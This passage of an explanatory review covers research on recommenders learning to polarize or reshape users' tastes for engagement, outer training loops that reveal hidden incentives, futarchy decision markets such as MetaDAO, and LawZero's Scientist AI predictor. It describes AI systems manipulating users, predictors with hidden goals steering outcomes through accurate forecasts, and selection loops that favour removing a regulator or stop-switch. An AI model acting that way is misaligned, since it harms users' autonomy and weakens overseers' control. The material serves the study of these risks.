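In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a learning system would find a strategy like this. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

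The recommender used Q-learning, a method that learns from experience to forecast the total future reward of each action. It received a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, so later clicks counted almost fully. Its inputs included how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked on, but not the user's click probabilities.

The researchers trained it on five users and then ran 10,000 test episodes with each. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy with three stages:

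1. In the first quarter of the episode, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's preferences.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave it no way to polarize the centrist user, so it showed him what he already liked. The same three stages appeared with four users who were not part of its training.

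As a rough example, suppose eight right-wing articles raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Showing them loses about 2.4 expected clicks, and each later left-wing article gains 0.35, so the strategy increases the total if at least seven more recommendations follow.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude recommender that chose at random for the first ten steps and then kept using whichever source had done best. They find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though this less manipulative one earned similar rewards. However, the crude recommender shows a left-wing or right-wing user about three opposing articles by chance, so it benefits from some polarization too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a recommender would lose by never polarizing anyone.

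The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover this kind of strategy when one exists. It provides little evidence about how often such strategies exist on real platforms, because the polarizing effect is built into the simulated users.

### Tastes that are easier to serve

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a more gradual change. They represented each user's taste as an angle on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees and shift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy better, though they also give weight to their current tastes. Users whose tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

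The researchers compared a one-step recommender with one trained to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. They also calculated how engaging the chosen items would have been for users who still had their initial tastes, and for users whose tastes had developed under random recommendations. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated interactions.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
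|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step version, but the items it recommended would have had no value to its users at the start. A company that measured only engagement would see the long-term version as a clear improvement.

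The one-step recommender moved tastes in the same direction, though much less. Its target did not include later engagement, so it had no incentive to move them. But what it showed at each step affected what users expected to see later, and their tastes shifted toward those expectations.

The penalized versions maximized the sum of all three measures. This kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalized long-term recommender got 30% less engagement than the unpenalized one, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

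They also trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before deploying it. The model correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one but underestimated the harm. It predicted that the unpenalized long-term recommender would score 1.28 when judged by users' initial tastes, but the true score was −0.08. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting where long-term training would lead to manipulation, and that real users may behave differently.

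### How the horizon changes the incentive to influence people

It might seem that shorter horizons always reduce the incentive to influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that it is more complicated, because a longer horizon has three separate effects:

- **It makes more kinds of influence possible.** If it takes 50 steps to change someone's mind, a system trained on episodes of ten steps can't learn to do it.
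- **It gives influence more time to pay off.** In one example, a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later one scores 100. Showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy at any horizon longer than two steps.
- **It brings long-run costs into the target.** Clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A one-step recommender shows it, while one with a longer horizon can avoid it.

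The paper's theorem on the second effect covers simple worlds where each action has only one possible outcome and a user's preferences can change once, permanently. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

The effects can also combine, so that influencing the user gives a higher total reward only at intermediate horizons. In another example from the paper, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each step after that.

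| Horizon | Total if it leaves the user alone | Total if it influences the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is therefore the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait could make a different kind of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction.

The recommender's behavior also depends on whether the target has a fixed deadline or a rolling window. In the clickbait example, a recommender with a fixed deadline shows ordinary news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the loss of trust would only affect steps after the deadline. A recommender with a rolling window of two or more steps never shows clickbait.

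A one-step horizon removes the incentive to shape a user's tastes for the sake of later clicks, but the recommender can still change those tastes. If a user is slightly more likely to click on football than on gardening, a one-step recommender shows football, and seeing more football may make the user more interested in it. After a year, the user may have lost interest in gardening, although no forecast included that effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a target creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes people's preferences compared with doing nothing, even as a side effect. Under the narrower definition behind MONA, the football recommender has no such incentive. The narrower definition is still useful because a better predictor helps a long-term recommender change tastes more effectively, while a one-step recommender doesn't choose actions for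 that purpose.

Influence is also not always bad. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user, Diana, to exercise. She dislikes the nudges at first but approves of them once she has more energy. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would want the system to influence Diana and leave Bob alone. A predictor trained only on clicks or ratings could not distinguish the two cases.

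Judging everything by the user's initial preferences doesn't solve this either. If Bob starts out believing in conspiracy theories, the best policy under that target is to keep him believing them. The researchers compare eight targets and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

### Hidden incentives

A change in the training method can lengthen the effective horizon even when the designer keeps the target the same, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a learner receives that is caused by the learner's own behaviour. For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

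They distinguish four terms:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

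In ordinary machine learning, a model would score better if it memorized the answers to its final test, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data. Similarly, an incentive to drive users away may be present but hidden from a recommender that learns only from the current step. Even if a new training method reveals the incentive, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away.

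This makes real systems hard to judge, because a recommender that behaves well may just not have learned how to behave badly yet. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### A prediction task

In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers are random with a mean of 0, and the variance is σ² for y₁ and 1 for y₂, except that y₁ is exactly 0 if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for y₂ at the previous step.

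At any single step, the best prediction for both numbers is 0. If σ² is 1, this gives an average squared error of 1 for each number, or 2 in total. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the error now but removes 1 from the error at the next step. A learner that always does this has a total error of about 1.25 per step, so there is a long-term incentive to make a worse prediction for y₂. The learner passes the test if it doesn't act on that incentive.

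The plain learner adjusts its two predictions after each step to reduce that step's error. It passed because the benefit always came one step too late to affect the adjustment.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The second test is a game in which the learner's reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
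|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next step, much like pressing the button that lowers the next episode's reward. Always cooperating gives a reward of 0 per step, and always defecting gives −0.5. The learner trains with γ = 0, so only the current reward should count, and it passes if it defects.

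The plain learner used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. It also passed.

### How an outer training loop selects for long-run effects

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, every T steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. In both tests, population-based training scored each learner only on the last of each T steps.

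Even so, the learners often failed both tests, especially with large populations and short intervals. Large populations are more likely to include an unusual learner that happens to act for the long run, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

A score for one step can favour long-run behaviour because the learner's earlier actions affect the situation in which it is scored. In the prediction task, a learner that habitually predicts more than 0.5 for y₂ will probably face an easy y₁ at the scored step. The ordinary training inside each learner doesn't reward that habit, but the outer loop copies the whole learner, including the habit, because its score is better.

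One of the paper's examples shows how this works in the game, even when T is 1. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0. Then one starts to defect and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it has now defected twice in a row. After a few more steps under the same rule, both defectors earn −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop replaces the defectors with cooperators.

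The researchers suspected two causes and tested them separately. To test the effect of a longer time-scale, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the last T steps. The learners then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

The other suspected cause was the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. To test this, they used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. This learner keeps an average of the rewards it has received for each action. It acts at random a tenth of the time and otherwise takes the action with the higher average. If its previous action were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would defect. But the learner usually repeats its last action, so defecting usually follows defecting and tends to earn −0.5, while cooperating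 usually follows cooperating and tends to earn 0. If the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the learner starts defecting and repeatedly earns −0.5, which lowers the average for defecting again.

In 10 of 30 runs, this learner mostly cooperated, and both averages stayed near −0.07. This happened only when the researchers started it with a previous action of cooperating and one made-up memory of earning −0.5 for defecting. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result is still relevant to selection loops because it shows, in a working system, what can happen when a predictor treats an action as evidence about the past.

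### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to a competitor, the learner that arrives next, so the outer loop is less likely to select for cooperation. Moving also breaks the link between a learner's current action and the previous action in its environment.

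Context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour almost to the level of plain learners in both unit tests, although with ten learners and T = 1, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The Q-learner never ended up mostly cooperating with context swapping in place.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click on, and the recommender chooses an article to put at the top. When a user sees that article, all users of the same type become more interested in its topic. If they were already interested, they also become more likely to return. The network's score is the accuracy of its predictions.

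Population-based training on 20 learners improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps the audience was usually all one type. To check whether higher accuracy explained this, the researchers compared learners at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused more change than plain training above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. The plain learners also changed their users, because the simulation made some change unavoidable.

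Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. In the unit tests, the best behaviour is the same in every copy of the environment, so a learner loses nothing by moving. In the news simulation, the copies start with the same users but diverge over time, so one might end up with mostly sports fans and another with mostly readers of political news. A learner that moves between them has to predict clicks for a different audience at each step, so swapping mainly made it harder for plain learners to learn.

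A company can create a similar outer loop by testing several versions of a recommender for a few weeks and keeping the one with the best user retention. Each version may predict only the next click, but the company selects among them by their long-run results. This selection is much weaker than in a population of 1,000 learners because there are only a few versions to choose from, although it could add up over many rounds.

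### Evidence from real platforms

Many platforms have been moving towards targets with longer time horizons. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test of them succeeded. *Impatient Bandits* describes a Spotify system meant to improve listening over several months. In addition to the usual prediction of brief engagement, the system forecasts how strong a habit of listening to an item the user will develop.

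The measured gains are often small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews live tests of a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, in which one change to the method raised watch time by 0.85%. According to the survey, the original work doesn't show whether the gain came from accounting for how today's recommendation affects the user tomorrow.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports tests on Kuaishou, a short-video platform, in which 20% of users received recommendations based on the long-term value of their relationship with each video's author. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. In an earlier test on live streams, where viewers can buy gifts for streamers, the same approach raised revenue by 38.64%.

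None of these results shows whether the systems manipulated anyone. Watch time can rise because a recommender finds videos that better suit a person's existing tastes or because it changes those tastes. The extra revenue from live streams could have come from connecting viewers with performers they were glad to support, or from encouraging habits they later regretted.

Researchers also use "long-term satisfaction" to mean different things. *xMTF* (2025) measures it by daily watch time on a platform with more than 100 million users, and *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) measures it by interaction length and total reward. A person who can't stop watching would score highly on all of these measures.

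Other systems look ahead only to the end of a session, meaning one continuous period of use. *RecoMind* (2025) optimizes satisfaction within a session, and it improved engagement in a live test on a video platform. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also maximizes the total reward per session. It beat recommenders trained to predict users' choices, but the comparison relied on a model of user feedback instead of a live test. A target that covers one session does not reward a recommender for changing someone's tastes over several months, although it might still reward changing their mood for an hour.

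It can also be hard to tell whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines what happens after a platform temporarily shows people more of one kind of content. Suppose a user has always liked jazz, but the recommender has rarely shown her any, so it has too little data to predict this. A month of extra jazz provides that data, and the recommender keeps suggesting jazz afterwards. She then listens to more jazz than before, although her taste hasn't changed.

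*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) gives more direct evidence that recommendations can affect what people say they like. Participants saw whether a recommender predicted they would like a song, then listened to it. The predictions changed their ratings, and a prediction of "dislike" lowered ratings more when participants trusted the system. Participants rated each song shortly after hearing it, so the ratings don't show a lasting change in taste.

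To detect manipulation on a real platform, researchers would need to measure people's tastes outside the app over several months and compare users of a long-term recommender with similar users of a one-step or random one. They would also need to ask people whose tastes have changed whether they approve of the change, although a person whose views have changed as much as Bob's might well say yes.

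## Decision markets that forecast a price

A company that wants its recommender to satisfy users over several months has to either wait months to measure their satisfaction or build a model that predicts it. A market price is available today, and it already reflects what traders expect to happen years from now.

A decision market is a selection loop that uses a crowd of traders as its predictor. The traders bet on some measure of success under each option. The organizer then adopts the option with the highest forecast and cancels the bets on the others.

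### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007) proposes governing countries this way. In this system, which Hanson calls futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, W, and traders forecast W with and without each proposed policy. If the forecast is clearly higher with the policy than without it, the policy becomes law.

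Suppose W runs from 0 to 1, and a trader agrees to pay $0.62 for an asset that pays $W if the country adopts a new policy. If the country doesn't adopt it, she gets her $0.62 back. She profits only if the country adopts the policy and W exceeds 0.62, so the price estimates E[W | policy]. If the matching price for keeping the old policy is 0.58, the country adopts the new one.

Hanson's simplest version of W is an average of the square root of GDP over the indefinite future, discounted by a few percent a year. At 3%, the fiftieth year still counts about 23% as much as the first. Bets on an endless average would never fully settle, so he also suggests combining this year's welfare with total welfare as officials will define it next year. Each step of this definition looks only one year ahead, but together the steps still cover the indefinite future.

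In this version, a proposal can also raise the forecast by making next year's officials define welfare more generously. Hanson would therefore not let markets approve policies that substantially change how officials measure welfare. He is also wary of policies that change the political process for defining welfare.

For companies, Hanson suggests the share price as the target. In his example, an invented company called OldTek has two markets for its shares. Trades in the first take effect only if the board dismisses the chief executive this quarter, and trades in the second only if it keeps him. If bids in the first market stay above asking prices in the second for 90% of the quarter's last week, the board must dismiss him. Nobody has to set a date for measuring success, because traders in the market that matches the board's choice end up with the shares.

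### How far a price reaches

Even a share price only a few days ahead reflects long-term earnings, because what someone will pay for a share depends on what she expects the company to earn for as long as it lasts. If a proposal adds 1 a year to a company's earnings forever and investors discount future earnings at 5% a year, the price rises by 1/0.05 = 20 as soon as traders expect the proposal to pass. Earnings over the next three days rise by less than 0.01. So a loop that maximizes the price gives this proposal about 2,400 times as much weight as a loop that maximizes three days' earnings.

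| Discount rate | Rise in price | Part from earnings after year 10 | Part from earnings after year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.8 | less than 0.001 |

The target horizon is a few days in every row, but the incentive extends as far into the future as the traders' expectations do. An overseer's approval can also depend on expected long-run effects. A share price also has no cutoff, so there is no last step at which investment stops being worthwhile. In a piece for the Cato Institute, Hanson gives an example that does have a cutoff, betting on real GDP in twenty years with and without a research subsidy. That target ignores any benefit that arrives and fades after year 20. The workshop with a fixed deadline stopped buying machines near the end for a similar reason.

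The same arithmetic applies to removing a check on the organization. Suppose a company earns 10 a year, and in each year after the first there is a 1% chance that a regulator closes it for good. At a discount rate of 5%, the company is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.01) = 166.7. If the regulator had no power to close it, the company would be worth 200. Ending that power therefore raises the price if it costs less than 33.3, which is just over three years' earnings. A loop that maximized three days' earnings would leave the regulator alone, because the regulator is very unlikely to act in that time.

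### What might hold the price back

Investors may discount the far future much more heavily than this. At a discount rate of 20%, ending the regulator's power raises the company's value only from 47.6 to 50. This 5% gain is less than three months' earnings, but it could still determine which action is chosen if ending that power cost the company little.

Prices may also be a poor guide to long-run earnings. Hanson accepts that stock markets may have bubbles and that risk and delay discourage traders from correcting them. If traders mostly care about what they can sell a share for next month, proposals that generate excitement may win. That could waste a lot of money, but it is a different problem from entrenchment.

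Traders may also foresee a backlash. If attacking the regulator has more than a one-in-six chance of leading the public or the government to destroy the company, the attack lowers the price even if it costs nothing. The regulator might also be good for business, because customers trust a company that someone inspects. However, a backlash affects the price only as far as it hurts shareholders, so harm to people who own no shares and can't retaliate doesn't change the price.

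Some harms don't affect the forecast even when they would hurt shareholders too. Hanson points out that nobody can collect on a bet after all intelligent life is destroyed, so traders have no reason to take that possibility into account. He proposes including estimates of such risks in the official measure of welfare, but they can't be added to a share price.

The law also limits what anyone can propose. In Hanson's design, courts can strike down a policy that violates constitutional rights, and a second market can veto a policy if it forecasts that the policy would lower welfare as officials will define it a year later. The veto is useful when a policy exploits a mistake in the welfare measure that representatives would soon correct. But an organization can often lobby to change the law without breaking it, and traders would assess the lobbying, like any other action, by its effect on the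 target.

### A market in use

MetaDAO, an organization that runs on the Solana blockchain, has governed itself with decision markets since it launched in November 2023 (Blockworks, *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*). It also provides these markets to other DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations, which manage shared funds through software). The markets forecast the price of the organization's own token. Hanson advises MetaDAO in return for 0.1% of its tokens.

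Trading on a proposal lasts three days by default, according to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*. The software splits each deposit into a "pass" version and a "fail" version, which trade separately. If the average pass price over the period exceeds the average fail price by a margin that each organization chooses, the software carries out the proposal. Bankless gives the margin as 3%. Trades in the losing market don't count.

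The average covers the whole period so that a brief spike can't decide the result, and the rules also limit how quickly the recorded price can move. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* points out that early prices count as much as late ones even though most people trade late, so someone could influence the average cheaply in the first hours.

When a project raises money through MetaDAO, its team needs a decision market's approval to mint new tokens or to spend more than its monthly budget, as Alea Research's *MetaDAO* explains.

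### What the traders decided

In October 2025, two venture capital firms offered to buy about 1.47 million new MetaDAO tokens for $6 million. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the price of $4.0795 per token was 30–40% below the market price, and that the sale would have diluted existing holders by 7–8%. If the firms had contributed only cash, each existing token would have lost about 2–3% of its value. Traders rejected the sale after about $880,000 of trading.

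The target was the value of one token, which extra resources raise only if existing holders don't pay too much for them. A loop that maximized MetaDAO's cash would have accepted the $6 million. Traders don't seem to have objected to the money itself, since MetaDAO's disclosures, published in Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, list another $10 million of token sales that its markets approved in the same month.

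A few days of trading can price in events years away, as a MetaDAO decision of May 2024 shows. MetaDAO's two founders asked for 2% of the token supply for every $1 billion of market value, up to 10% at $5 billion, with the tokens locked for four years. At $5 billion, their share would be worth $500 million. To price the proposal, traders had to judge how hard the founders would work for years with and without it, and they approved it. Judging by the figures for the rejected sale, MetaDAO was worth only about $110–140 million in October 2025, still far below the $1 billion needed for the first payment.

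MetaDAO has both given up and gained resources through its markets. In March 2024, traders approved destroying 970,000 of the 990,000 tokens in the treasury, which Bankless reports the team had opposed. MetaDAO could have used those tokens to pay for future work, but issuing them could also have diluted other holders. A later proposal replaced each old token with 1,000 new ones and removed the cap on supply, so traders can now approve any number of new tokens.

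A price target can favour closing an organization. Suppose a project holds $1 in its treasury for every token, but the token trades at $0.80 because traders expect the team to waste the money. Paying out the treasury then raises the price by 25%. Bankless describes a market that led to the fund mtnCapital being liquidated and its holders refunded, and Solana Compass reports that another approved a buyout and wind-down of the project behind the ZKFG token. When a token trades above its share of the treasury, the price target favours keeping the organization open.

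There are too few cases to show which incentive is usually stronger. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs in October 2026, an average of about $2.3 million each. Galaxy is a market maker for MetaDAO's token, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. MetaDAO writes its own disclosures, and Blockworks checks them only for completeness. In Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson writes that organizations willing to try decision markets have been hard to find in the thirty years since he proposed them, and that trials have begun only in the last few years. None of the decisions above was about whether to remove an outside check, and organizations this small have little power over regulators anyway.

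### Traders who gain from the decision itself

The discussion so far has assumed that prices are honest forecasts, but the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that a forecaster can gain by misreporting to steer the choice. In their example, which *Joint Scoring Rules* recounts, a good result has a 50% chance under one option and a 25% chance under the other. A forecaster scored on accuracy does better if it falsely reports 20% for the first option. The decision maker then takes the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the false forecast is never tested. Competition can remove this incentive if one forecaster's gain is always another's loss, but it doesn't help when a trader also gains from the decision outside the market.

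*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, describes several ways to exploit a decision market. In one, a company that supplies liquidity to a DAO asks for a $500,000 grant for work worth $100,000. The grant passes only if traders value the token at least 2% higher if it passes than if it fails. They value the token at 0.99 if the grant passes and 1.00 if it fails, so it should fail. The company then threatens to withdraw its support if it doesn't get the grant, and the fail price drops to 0.965. The pass price now has to exceed only 0.984, so the grant passes. The forecasts are accurate, given the threat. The essay concludes that a market like this rewards people for finding ways to harm the organization.

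One commenter replies that traders would look further ahead. He recalls a developer who asked the Kleros cooperative to hire him at an inflated salary, which might have cost it 1–2% of its value. The commenter would have valued its token 5–10% lower if the request had passed, because an organization that gives in once will probably face more such demands. In this case, a price that reflects distant consequences protects the organization. The essay's defender answers that the market applies the same rule to every proposal, so passing one bad proposal need not make the next more likely to pass.

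The forecasts can also mislead without any threat. Suppose a DAO considers a $600,000 advertising campaign that will be worth $1.2 million if a large exchange joins and $100,000 if it doesn't, and the chance that it joins is 20%. On average the campaign loses $280,000. But if the exchange announces its decision during trading, the campaign will pass mostly when the exchange joins, so the pass price can be high from the start. Traders are forecasting the token's value given that the campaign passes, but the DAO needs to know what the token would be worth if it ran the campaign regardless of the exchange's decision.

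The essay's proposed solution includes a trusted reviewer who rejects threats and vague proposals before trading begins. The reviewer could also block rivals' proposals and approve his own. MetaDAO already has a similar arrangement, in which the company that develops its software directs an account that can cancel or remove proposals if three keyholders agree. MetaDAO plans to abolish this power eventually. If a market decided whether to abolish it, the price would favour abolition if traders expected the company to block mostly good proposals, and keeping the power if they expected it to block mostly bad ones.

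## A predictor without goals, asked about distant outcomes

A trader who gains from a decision has a reason to distort the forecast it is based on. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that has no stake in the consequences of its forecasts. It calls this design Scientist AI.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. If two theories have equal weight, and one puts the chance that a drug damages the liver at 40% while the other puts it at zero, the system answers 20%. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

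*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the argument for the predictor's safety more formally, starting with the training data. If the claim that the Earth is flat appears on a website, the predictor learns that the claim was made there, and treats the claim as a hypothesis that may be false. This should keep the predictor from imitating the people who wrote the text, including their goals and lies. The predictor is trained to estimate the probability of a hypothesis given a fixed set of evidence and some neutral starting assumptions.

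### Consequence-invariance

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalizes or selects a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem this avoids with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor trained only on a fixed set of past records can't improve its score by influencing outcomes in this way.

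The rule also forbids developers from releasing several versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because this would create an outer training loop that could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers may still add later events to the records for a new training run. Unlike Boxed Myopic AI, the predictor has no reward that outside events could change.

An example from the 2026 paper clarifies the formal definition, which relies on symmetry. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor with a hidden goal of keeping the number near 5 could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, yet the number would stay near 5.

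Swapping up and down gives a mirror-image future that was just as likely beforehand. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give the same probability to a rise from 3 as to a fall from −3. The steering predictor does not meet this requirement, because it gives 75% for the rise and 25% for the fall. But a predictor that steers the number towards 0 does meet it, because its behaviour stays the same when up and down are swapped.

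The paper requires the training process to have this symmetry, because an untrained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. It leaves open exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### The safety bound

A guardrail uses the predictor itself to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction.

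A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a set amount. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves that:

The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

If we group untrained predictors by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

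The wider safety argument needs several assumptions:

- The harm requires many coordinated mistakes, which makes dangerous predictors rare at every level of training score.
- Training doesn't make them much more common. Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect this, because training then has no direct signal pointing towards them.
- A perfectly honest predictor would be safe enough behind the same guardrail.
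- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the predictor towards harm.

The proof is short, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Nobody can compute either value. Experiments could show that a proposed value is too low, but not that it is right.

The paper illustrates how small R might be with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper says the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example depends heavily on it. If a single misunderstanding of what harms people caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1%.

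The bound also excludes honest errors from lack of data, deliberate misuse, and any agent that someone builds around the predictor.

### The forecaster's horizon and the question's horizon

The predictor's horizon, meaning how far ahead its own reward reaches, is separate from the question's horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast target lies. LawZero gives the example of predicting whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The predictor can answer 5% without having anything to gain or lose on that day.

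The forecast question sets a selection loop's time horizon. In the stop-switch example, the loop keeps the switch when the forecast covers ten steps and removes it when the forecast covers 100, even if both forecasts come from the same honest predictor, which has no preference about either result.

A predictor with a long-term goal can also be dangerous, even when people only ask it about tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable, which could give it a reason to influence people.

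| | Question about this week | Question about 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with no stake | Little incentive to gain power | The loop favours power that pays off by 2050 |
| Forecaster rewarded for accuracy over decades | The forecaster may distort its answers | Both problems can occur |

Consequence-invariance is meant to remove the problems in the bottom row. It leaves the top right-hand case as it was.

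### What the proposals say about choosing plans

Bengio and colleagues note that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answers. They also warn that dangerous instrumental goals could return when people ask for action plans, even though the system has no reward, because picking the most probable plan might work much like maximizing a reward. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search for a plan may find a loophole in them.

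Their own design includes a program that uses forecasts to choose which scientific experiments to propose. The program is more likely to propose an experiment if it should greatly reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. Humans then carry out or simulate the experiment. The target, the reduction in uncertainty from an experiment, is fairly local, and the program samples from the options instead of always taking the best. If it sampled in exact proportion to the expected reduction, three experiments with expected reductions of 1, 2 and 5 would have chances of 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. The researchers still want a guardrail against dangerous experiments, and they would exclude plans that tamper with the source of the data.

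Some of their other safeguards help less with a selection loop. One is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which stops an election forecast from influencing the election. But a selection loop needs a forecast of what happens when somebody does carry out the action.

Forecasts may also be unreliable for unusual actions. A conditional probability is undefined if its condition is impossible, and an approximate predictor may be badly wrong if the condition is very unlikely. A loop that searches for the highest forecast is likely to find such errors. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail reject questions whose condition is very improbable, but this would also block some good plans that are unusual.

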